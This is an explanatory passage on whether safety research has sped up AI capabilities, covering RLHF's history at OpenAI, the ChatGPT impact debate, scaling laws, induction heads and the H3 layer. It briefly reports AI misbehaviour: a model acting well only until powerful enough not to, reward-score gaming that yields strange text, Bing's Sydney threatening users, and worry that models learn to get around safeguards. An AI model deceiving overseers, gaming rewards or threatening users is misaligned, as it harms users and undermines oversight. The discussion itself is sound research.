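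Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data, which may have mattered more than changes to models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

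These numbers probably understate the value of the work on models. Patel and Han explain that its main value was making very large training runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. Large models may also gain less from carefully filtered text, because they have enough capacity to learn from almost any text.

Improving training data involves a lot of trial and error, like the ablations Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3. One recent method trains a program to predict which text will improve a model's performance, without anyone needing to know why. The importance of data therefore supports the claim that deep learning advances by trial and error. The importance of the transformer is harder to interpret, because measuring how much compute an idea saved doesn't show whether its inventors reasoned their way to it or tried many designs.

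### How companies improve models now

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which these studies of pre-training leave out. Ho guesses that, with such methods included, the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He thinks better data explains recent gains more easily than scale does, since capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training budgets. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks that models practise on.

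Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects ideas to become more important again. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and predicted another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). This doesn't mean that deliberate design will take over, because new ideas can come from tinkering as well as from understanding.

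Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Gemini, Google's main model, is hard to change. The company has to produce a single set of weights that satisfies perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, behaving safely, speaking several languages and running quickly. A change meant to improve one of these has "random downstream knock-on effects" on others. Shah said his team has plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is putting them into the model without damaging something else.

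If engineers understood Gemini well enough to design it deliberately, they could predict more of these side effects, so his account supports the premise about trial and error. But it also suggests that understanding one part of a model better may do little for capabilities, because the company still has to check how each change affects everything else.

In the 80,000 Hours transcript of the interview, Shah also recalls that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Now many would rather remove it from the training data, because they worry that models might imitate the malicious AI systems the texts describe or learn how to get around planned safeguards. The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions, but both sound sensible, and it would take experiments to show how much each effect matters.

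### Whether a theory is forming

Simon, Kunin and colleagues believe that deep learning will eventually have a scientific theory, although they acknowledge that engineers found most current methods by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work. The theory they expect would resemble mechanics in physics, predicting broad quantities such as a model's loss without describing what every weight does. They hope interpretability will supply the detail, as biology does for organisms that also obey the laws of physics.

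One of their examples concerns how steeply the loss can curve during training. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½sw², where s measures the curvature. The slope is sw, so a training step with learning rate η gives

w ← (1 − ηs) × w

With η at 0.1 and s at 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and it settles towards zero. With s at 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w swings more and more widely. The boundary is s = 2/η, which here is 20. Researchers found that in real networks the curvature tends to rise to this boundary during training and then stay close to it. They can now explain why it stops rising there, and their equations closely match how the weights move.

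That is a scientific success, but the full account applies to training on all the data at once, whereas engineers train large models on small batches. Theorists also can't yet predict from a model's design and data how fast its loss will fall with scale. Simon and colleagues, like LeCun, list the steam engine and the aeroplane as inventions that came before their theories, but they add that aerodynamics later helped people design better aircraft. If deep learning follows the same course, deliberate design will become more useful than one would expect from its record so far.

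### Why a field might neglect understanding

Even if deep learning advances mostly by trial and error, the field may not be neglecting reasoning about models. The second premise depends on the neglect multiplier, which is how many times as much an extra hour of such reasoning adds to capabilities as an average hour of capabilities work. If the multiplier is 3, a safety researcher who starts reasoning about models adds as much to capabilities as three average capabilities researchers.

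One reason to expect neglect, as Hubinger's post suggested, is that academics build careers mostly by setting records on benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers use the same scores to judge a system and to improve it, so they can make fast progress without a theory. Medical researchers can't work this way because of practical and ethical limits on what they can try on patients. A machine learning researcher who explains an existing method, as Santurkar and colleagues did, may not improve any score.

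Understanding also tends to benefit everyone. The team behind μP, whose two lead authors worked at Microsoft, released free software for it, so any developer could save on tuning. Suppose an explanation would cost $10 million to find and would save each of five companies $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but no company would pay $10 million alone to save $4 million.

The benefits can also come slowly. *Tensor Programs V* was the fifth paper in its series, and Yang, Hu and colleagues call it the first major practical benefit of the theory in the earlier ones. A researcher who needs results this year might reasonably choose a different approach.

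The usual reply is that companies would already pay for more understanding if it worked. Steven Byrnes made a similar argument in 2019, and growing budgets have strengthened it. An insight that made a $1 billion training run 1% cheaper would save the company $10 million, which could pay for a small research team even if every competitor learned the same thing. Companies can also keep their findings secret. The problem of shared benefits is therefore much more serious for universities than for the largest AI developers.

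However, companies can only pay for ideas they recognise as good. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement that grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make small models worse. A company that tests ideas on small models could therefore reject the ones that would help its largest models most. A theory that reliably identified these ideas in advance would be extremely valuable, but nobody has one. Companies may spend little on finding such a theory because they doubt that anyone can do it soon, rather than because they are neglecting an opportunity.

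In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton gave a broader reason to doubt the value of reasoning. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but that general methods making better use of growing computing power eventually worked better. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs built around human ideas about the game, and a similar shift happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

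Sutton's examples mostly concern knowledge of the task, such as how people play chess. Knowledge of how networks learn is different, and it can help engineers use more computing power, as μP and the corrected rule for choosing model size both did. The bitter lesson is therefore a good reason to doubt that interpretability researchers could improve a model by hand-designing the circuits inside it, but a weaker objection to studying how training works.

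The case that careful study is neglected is fairly strong for academic research and weaker for the companies that build the most capable models. Careful study has sometimes produced good results at those companies too, so a neglect multiplier somewhat above 1 seems reasonable, but this record doesn't support a very large one.

### What automated research changes

AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, and METR found in November 2026 that they were rapidly getting better at the skills it requires. As a result, trial and error takes less human work. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find just by training models on different data and comparing them. If agents can run such tests day and night, a person who thinks hard about which one to run has less of an advantage.

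But AI agents can also reduce the work needed to understand why methods succeed. The experiments that undermined the original explanation of batch normalisation used a standard image network and a small set of pictures. An agent could run hundreds of similar studies on methods that engineers use without knowing why they work. It would need to ask useful questions and notice when an explanation fails, which is harder than picking the method with the highest score.

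Understanding models may even become more valuable if computing power runs short and agents propose far more changes than a company can test. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which ten are good, and the company has enough computing power to test only ten at full scale. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.1 good changes on average. If a person or another AI system understands models well enough to rule out 900 of the bad ones, the average rises to one.

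Computing power may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Forecasters often assume that capability (C) equals the quality of the algorithms (A) multiplied by the computing power used in training (T), so doubling A always doubles C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, in which C equals the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. If A is 8 and T is 10, doubling A to 16 raises C only from 8 to 10, and improving A further doesn't raise C until T grows.

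*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale as conclusive. Ho is rightly more cautious, because the most direct evidence comes from very small models. He thinks automated researchers might find ways around a shortage of computing power. He also notes that estimates of how much extra research effort improves software fall on both sides of the level at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress.

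Automation also weakens the idea that safety researchers have a scarce skill. If reasoning about models is worth more than it costs, a company can assign more agents to it without waiting for people who care about understanding. Safety researchers could still speed up this work by showing that a line of enquiry succeeds, because the company could then assign thousands of agents to it.

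## RLHF, scaling laws and the people who built them

People who think alignment research speeds up AI usually point to work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Researchers concerned about safety developed RLHF, which trains models on people's judgements. Some of them also measured how language models improve with size, and then built much bigger ones. On his website, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, describes himself as a co-inventor of RLHF and says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

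### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a language model that engineers have already trained to imitate good answers. They then have people choose the better of two answers from the model, and collect thousands of these choices.

They then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores should predict people's choices according to this formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

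If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model assigns a 73% probability to a person picking A. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer the person picked, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so a language model that did nothing but chase the score could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

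total reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities the new and original models assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 3, β is 0.2, and the new model is 148 times as likely as the original to write it. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is about 1 and the total reward is about 2.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, is a simpler alternative to RLHF, but somebody has to produce those examples first. RLHF only requires people who can recognise a good answer.

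### RLHF at OpenAI

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work, tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to. He wanted to work on fixes, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems.

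When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using a computer program to simulate human feedback. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling. The first experiments trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and people judged less than 1% of what these systems did. One task was a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

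Christiano and Alec Radford, who later created the first GPT, also tried the method on language models in mid-2017, using LSTMs, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which had to build a lot of software for working with large language models and finished its first RLHF project on them in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to add it to products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

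The motive was safety, and the plan was to get a basic method working early and study how it fails. Christiano expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he now says he was off by about a factor of 100. He finds this the most compelling argument that RLHF had little impact, since safety researchers could have worked on methods that suit smaller models while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF.

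RLHF did little to move the field towards deliberate design. It made trial and error possible for goals that nobody had been able to score before, and engineers can use it without knowing how the model works inside. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that nobody really knows what happens inside a model when developers train it to be aligned. He said the knowledge and abilities people worry about don't disappear, and the model just learns not to output them.

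### The argument about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this confused him, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

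Christiano thought other things mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, whereas earlier models were tools for developers. Anyone could easily try it, and most people hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which was significantly more capable than GPT-3, so in his comparison Habryka was also crediting RLHF with the effects of better pre-training. Christiano expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

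Two other OpenAI models offered a fairer comparison, because both came from GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people rated best, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive at dialogue and ChatGPT much better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between 002 and 003, so the difference between them may not come from RLHF alone.

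Comparing 002 with 003 may also understate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI chose the examples for 002 by asking people to rate outputs, and some researchers count that as a simple kind of reinforcement learning. If they are right, the comparison shows only how much one way of using human feedback improves on another, and the bigger jump from GPT-3 to 002 was also partly due to human feedback.

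In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as evidence for his side. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. He was also willing to bet that if Microsoft used only more supervised training, the chatbot would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT.

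One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF. But it shows why average scores can mislead. A company selling a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, especially when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. RLHF may do more to prevent terrible answers than to produce good ones. If so, it could decide whether a company is willing to release the product, even if it improves performance on ordinary tasks only modestly.

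### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano objected to the $10 billion figure, arguing that many other things also affected investment in AI, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's decisions and the surprising success of transformers. If each had such a large effect, he argued, together they would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

A participant in the thread pointed out a mistake in this reasoning. When independent causes push investment up or down, their variances add up to the total variance, so the typical sizes of their effects can add up to more than the total standard deviation. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. In units of a billion dollars, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so there is room for 100 such causes, rather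 than the ten suggested by adding up the effects directly. Another commenter noted that if a company would not exist without both of its founders, each can truthfully claim the whole company as their own effect. Habryka's number could still be wrong, but the fact that other causes mattered doesn't show that it was too big.

Habryka also estimated the number from total investment in AI, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high because big technology companies could not usefully spend that much so quickly.

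Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he would probably accept the $10 billion figure, which would be an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by about 1 to 4 weeks.

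Habryka settled on an estimate closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, so he guessed it would do three to five times as much to shorten timelines. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's range. By the end, their disagreement was mostly about how much a dollar spent directly on AGI research matters and had little to do with RLHF.

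Both ranges are also estimates for the release of ChatGPT, not RLHF alone. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate falls to 4 to 8 weeks. If supervised training would have done nearly as well, RLHF accounts for only a small part of Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks. That fits his guess that all his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In a later interview with Patel, Christiano said his best guess was that the attention ChatGPT drew had done slightly more harm than good. He thought this attention was much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because it also got governments talking about AI policy. Without it, people might have been just as startled by GPT-4 or its successor, with less time to prepare.

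### What later models show about RLHF

RLHF seems to make a model much more useful without making it know much more. In 2022 Lowe's team reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on demonstrations and then with RLHF, to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But when OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, its average score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. These results support Christiano's view that RLHF speeds up AI mainly by making it more useful, and so more profitable.

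Developers have also found ways to need fewer human judgements. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's co-founders describe an early version of constitutional AI, in which they wrote down principles and had a language model judge its own behaviour against them. The method made use of such models' existing skill at multiple-choice questions.

Amodei noted in a July 2025 interview that the more recent gains from reinforcement learning have been largest in mathematics and code (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Training in those areas does not require people to compare two outputs, so these gains do not come from RLHF. However, the OpenAI team's early software and experience may have helped people apply reinforcement learning to language models sooner.

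How much sooner depends on what others would have done. According to Christiano, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models anyway once GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of companies adopting RLHF without any link to Christiano's circle. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but one of the people behind it was Irving, who had led the early work on language models at OpenAI.

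RLHF would very likely have been discovered before long anyway. Once companies were selling chatbots, they had a strong reason to control their behavior, and asking people which answer they prefer is an obvious thing to try. The early work probably made RLHF arrive sooner, which Christiano himself says is the main effect of most research.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a language model improves with more parameters, more text and more computing power. For a model with N parameters and plenty of text, they found that

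L = (N_c / N)^α

where L is the loss, N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and α is about 0.076. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.30. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters it gives 1.60. A model with a loss of 2.30 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and one with a loss of 1.60 gives it about 20%. So a model 117 times larger roughly doubles its typical probability of a correct guess.

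The formula makes a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as a network's width or depth made very little difference within a wide range. A company could therefore train some small models, extend the line, and estimate how good a huge model would be before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, their larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They therefore recommended spending most of any increase on size. With C for computing power and D for the number of tokens, the rule was

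N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

A developer with 100 times as much computing power would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text.

This rule was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow equally. With 100 times the computing power, both should be ten times larger. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters:

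| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both of the others on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of academic and professional questions, more than seven points above Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also needed less computation for each answer, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), another team's attempt to reproduce the analysis, found problems with one of the three methods, including implausibly narrow margins of error, but the corrected fit still supported increasing model size and data together.

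For two years, the best-known advice from safety-minded researchers on how to spend computing power led developers to build models that were too big for their training data. Researchers at a competing company corrected this advice, and their correction produced the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues found from dividing computing power better between model size and data.

### Prediction without explanation

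Scaling laws come closer to deliberate design than RLHF does, because they let engineers choose a model's size by calculation. But the calculation relies on measured regularities that nobody can fully explain. Amodei told Patel that the success of scaling is almost entirely an empirical fact. He said researchers can sometimes predict a model's loss to several significant figures, but predicting when a model will learn arithmetic or programming is much harder. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to predict than a particular day.

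Amodei first saw the pattern while tinkering with speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese company he joined in 2014 with a background in biology. His task was to build the best system he could. He added layers, trained for longer and tried more data, and the system kept improving smoothly. He thinks he was lucky to get this task, because a postdoctoral researcher has to come up with an idea that looks clever and new. His story supports the view that academic careers can steer people away from simple, useful questions.

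It also shows that companies could ask those questions without any concern for safety, since Baidu wanted better speech recognition. In 2017, after Amodei had left, Joel Hestness and eight colleagues published *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, which is still cited in work such as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). One of those colleagues, Greg Diamos, had encouraged Baidu to hire Amodei. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) quotes Diamos calling the scaling laws the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. The basic finding was in print more than two years before OpenAI's paper, although OpenAI's version covered large transformers and included guidance for developers on using the result.

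### Why safety researchers built larger models

Christiano told Habryka that the main argument that people like him had done harm was their part in training language models, and that RLHF mattered less. But they did not invent the models. When a commenter under Christiano's post wrote that both GPT and RLHF began as alignment strategies, Christiano replied that this was false, because language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer and Radford had introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI with no connection to alignment. The commenter looked into it and agreed.

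Safety had much more to do with GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei said that these models were originally "an outgrowth" of his group's alignment work. The group had tried RLHF on GPT-1, which other people at OpenAI had built, but the model was too weak for it to work, so they scaled up the next models to study RLHF and similar techniques. Amodei said much the same in *Building Anthropic*. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so the explanation dates from before GPT-3 and before he had his own company to defend.

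The work on scaling laws had a safety motive too. According to *Building Anthropic*, the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI did it because they thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team, and safety, seriously. Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling laws paper later co-founded Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, another co-founder, hoped that a model's alignment might also change predictably with size. Researchers could then judge the safety of models that nobody could yet build, and would no longer always be catching up.

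But safety wasn't the only motive. Amodei told Patel that he came to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, before OpenAI had a GPT model. GPT-1 convinced him that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere", because a little extra training let it do many other tasks. In Fortune (2023) he said that the group that left to found Anthropic believed that models would keep getting better with more computing power, but that scaling alone would not give them good values. Hao reports that Amodei also came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, and wanted OpenAI to build them as quickly as possible but delay releasing them, to stay ahead of less careful developers.

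That last plan depended on secrecy, but OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020 and opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June. The forecast was meant to make people take AI seriously, but every other company could also use it to improve its models.

Amodei argues in his defence that safety and scaling are too intertwined to work on separately. The record partly supports him, since RLHF failed on GPT-1 and debate needed stronger models than Christiano had expected. But this shows only that researchers needed large models to study. As Hendrycks and Mazeika argue, safety researchers can wait for others to build them.

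### What others would have done

Other people might have taken a long time to build anything as large as GPT-3. It was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power for the project. Google had invented the transformer but, according to Big Technology, did little with it. Hao writes that many people inside OpenAI doubted the plan or wanted to scale up more gradually. Even after GPT-3, in her account, researchers at Google and Meta asked for money to build similar models, but their leaders mostly held back until ChatGPT appeared. Chinese companies also mostly held back until then.

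GPT-2 may also have mattered because it helped OpenAI raise money. Hao reports that in April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates a larger version, which overcame his doubts just enough for Microsoft to go ahead with its first investment of $1 billion. OpenAI spent most of that on Microsoft's computers, including the one it used for GPT-3. Without a safety team eager to scale up GPT-1, OpenAI might have reached that point later, or run short of funds.

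Others besides Amodei's circle wanted to scale. Ilya Sutskever had long believed in larger networks, Radford had created the first GPT and worked on its successors, and OpenAI's leaders were looking for something big. Baidu had already shown that returns to scale were predictable. By early 2022, months before ChatGPT, Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, so its leaders had not held back entirely. But GPT-3 had already shown that such a model was worth building, and it is hard to know when Google would have tried without that example.

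Discovering the scaling laws therefore seems to have mattered less than acting on them. Others had found the pattern by 2017, but very few people were willing to spend most of a company's computing power on it. Safety researchers may well have brought large language models forward considerably, but by training the models themselves and persuading OpenAI to pay, not through the move to deliberate design that Olah hoped for. The term "capability externality" also fits only loosely here. Any gain in capabilities was a side effect for Christiano's team, which wanted models to follow people's wishes, but Amodei's team set out to make models more capable as a means of studying safety.

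## Interpretability findings and better models

The safety researchers at OpenAI sped up progress in language models by training bigger ones, which took little understanding of how models work. Interpretability is a fairer test of the claim that deliberate design would speed up AI, because its researchers study what networks compute. If their findings had made models much better, there would probably be examples by now.

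### Three ways a finding could help

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan looked for such examples and described three ways interpretability research could increase AI capabilities.

The most direct way interpretability research could improve models is for someone trying to make a network easier to read to also make it more capable. The post reported no known case of this. The closest was SoLU, Anthropic's change to the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. It made neurons easier to interpret and hardly reduced performance, but didn't improve it either. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers who added their opinions to the post, pointed out that most methods for making networks more interpretable leave them worse at their task.

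Interpretability can also give capabilities researchers ideas. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers that interpretability work had inspired, and had confirmed this with the people who wrote them. Both papers drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads.

Interpretability tools could help engineers test changes to a model faster. Suppose a company wants its model to learn a particular concept. If a tool reliably showed whether the model had learned it, engineers could check each training run directly instead of writing test questions and guessing from the answers.

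Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that, apart from those two papers, studies of particular networks had led to very few capability gains. They found that most advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error.

Interpretability research may also influence models less visibly, through teaching. In the discussion under the post, one commenter said that machine learning courses make heavy use of Chris Olah's articles, and expected engineers to rank some of them among the most useful things to read. Another thought engineers would list guides to debugging and software libraries instead, but nobody surveyed engineers to find out. Even if teaching does have this effect, it would be almost impossible to trace to any particular model.

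### What an induction head does

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Take a short sequence in which every word is one token:

Ada Lovelace met Babbage . Ada

Two heads in different layers work together. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position the token that came just before it:

| Position | Token | Token copied from the previous position |
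|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none |
| 2 | Lovelace | Ada |
| 3 | met | Lovelace |
| 4 | Babbage | met |
| 5 | . | Babbage |
| 6 | Ada | . |

At position 6, the model must predict what follows "Ada". The induction head, in the later layer, searches the right-hand column for "Ada" and finds it at position 2. It then copies the token at that position, "Lovelace", which makes the model more likely to predict it. This works even for names that were not in the training data, because it depends only on which token followed which in the text.

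Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user show a model a few examples of a task and have it carry on. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A bigger drop in loss means the model is making more use of the earlier text.

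"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short period when in-context learning also improved sharply. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the paper had only correlations, and it described the evidence as preliminary.

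Later work has strengthened the evidence that somewhat larger models rely on induction heads to learn from context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used made-up token sequences that a model could predict only by learning their pattern from the context. With all their induction heads removed, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and a 3-billion-parameter model did a little better. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. Because the sequences were artificial, the result doesn't settle how much induction heads contribute to ordinary conversation.

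Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for studying this. In-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text, and abilities that form suddenly in training could include dangerous ones. They weren't trying to improve the transformer, so any improvement others made using the finding is a capability externality in the strict sense.

### Why people wanted to replace attention

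Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. With N tokens, the work grows roughly in proportion to N². Some other methods of processing a sequence need work that grows in proportion to N log N. Going from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 makes a text 32 times longer, which multiplies the N² part of attention's work by 1,024 but N log N work by only about 47.

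State space models are one of the cheaper alternatives. They read a sequence while updating a running summary, called the state:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. The model learns A, B, C and D in training. If A is 0.5 and B is 1, an input of 8 followed by zeros leaves 8 in the state, then 4, then 2. The input fades at the same rate whether it was an important name or a comma, so the model can't retain the name for longer.

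By 2022 state space models did well on audio but clearly worse than transformers on language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know whether attention could do something that these models couldn't, or whether transformers had simply had more money and engineering spent on them. They answered with two small tests inspired by Olsson's work. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs of keys and values and must find the value for one key:

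a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

The correct answer is 2. Existing state space models did badly on one or both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability to remember the token that came after a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence.

They then designed a layer, H3, to supply both. It makes three versions of each token, called Q, K and V as in attention, and computes

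output = Q × keep(shift(K) × V)

"Shift" is a state space model that holds recent tokens, and "keep" is another that can store something for the rest of the sequence. In the recall example, one part of the layer handles the key "a". When the model reads 2, "shift" still holds "a", so the first multiplication passes the 2 to "keep", which stores it. When the model reads 4, "shift" holds "c", so the product is zero and the 4 isn't stored. When "a" appears again at the end, the second multiplication outputs the 2.

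This is about as clear a case of deliberate design as deep learning offers. The designers identified what attention does that its rivals don't, and built a layer that does it more cheaply. It also worked:

| Model | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
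| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 21 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely tokens. The tests used tiny two-layer models. The perplexities come from models with about 125 million parameters, all trained on the same text with the same settings. H3 closed almost the whole gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer.

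### How much the H3 result owed to interpretability

Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid with ordinary attention in two of its twelve layers and H3 in the rest. Its perplexity was 19.6, better than the transformer's. But when they made the same change to Gated State Spaces, which hadn't been designed around the induction tests, that hybrid reached 19.8.

H3's loss was about 0.13 lower than that of Gated State Spaces when neither had any attention, but only about 0.01 lower when both had two attention layers. Two layers of ordinary attention were apparently enough to supply most of what H3 had been built to imitate. This was one experiment at one small size, but it matters because such designs have survived mainly as hybrids.

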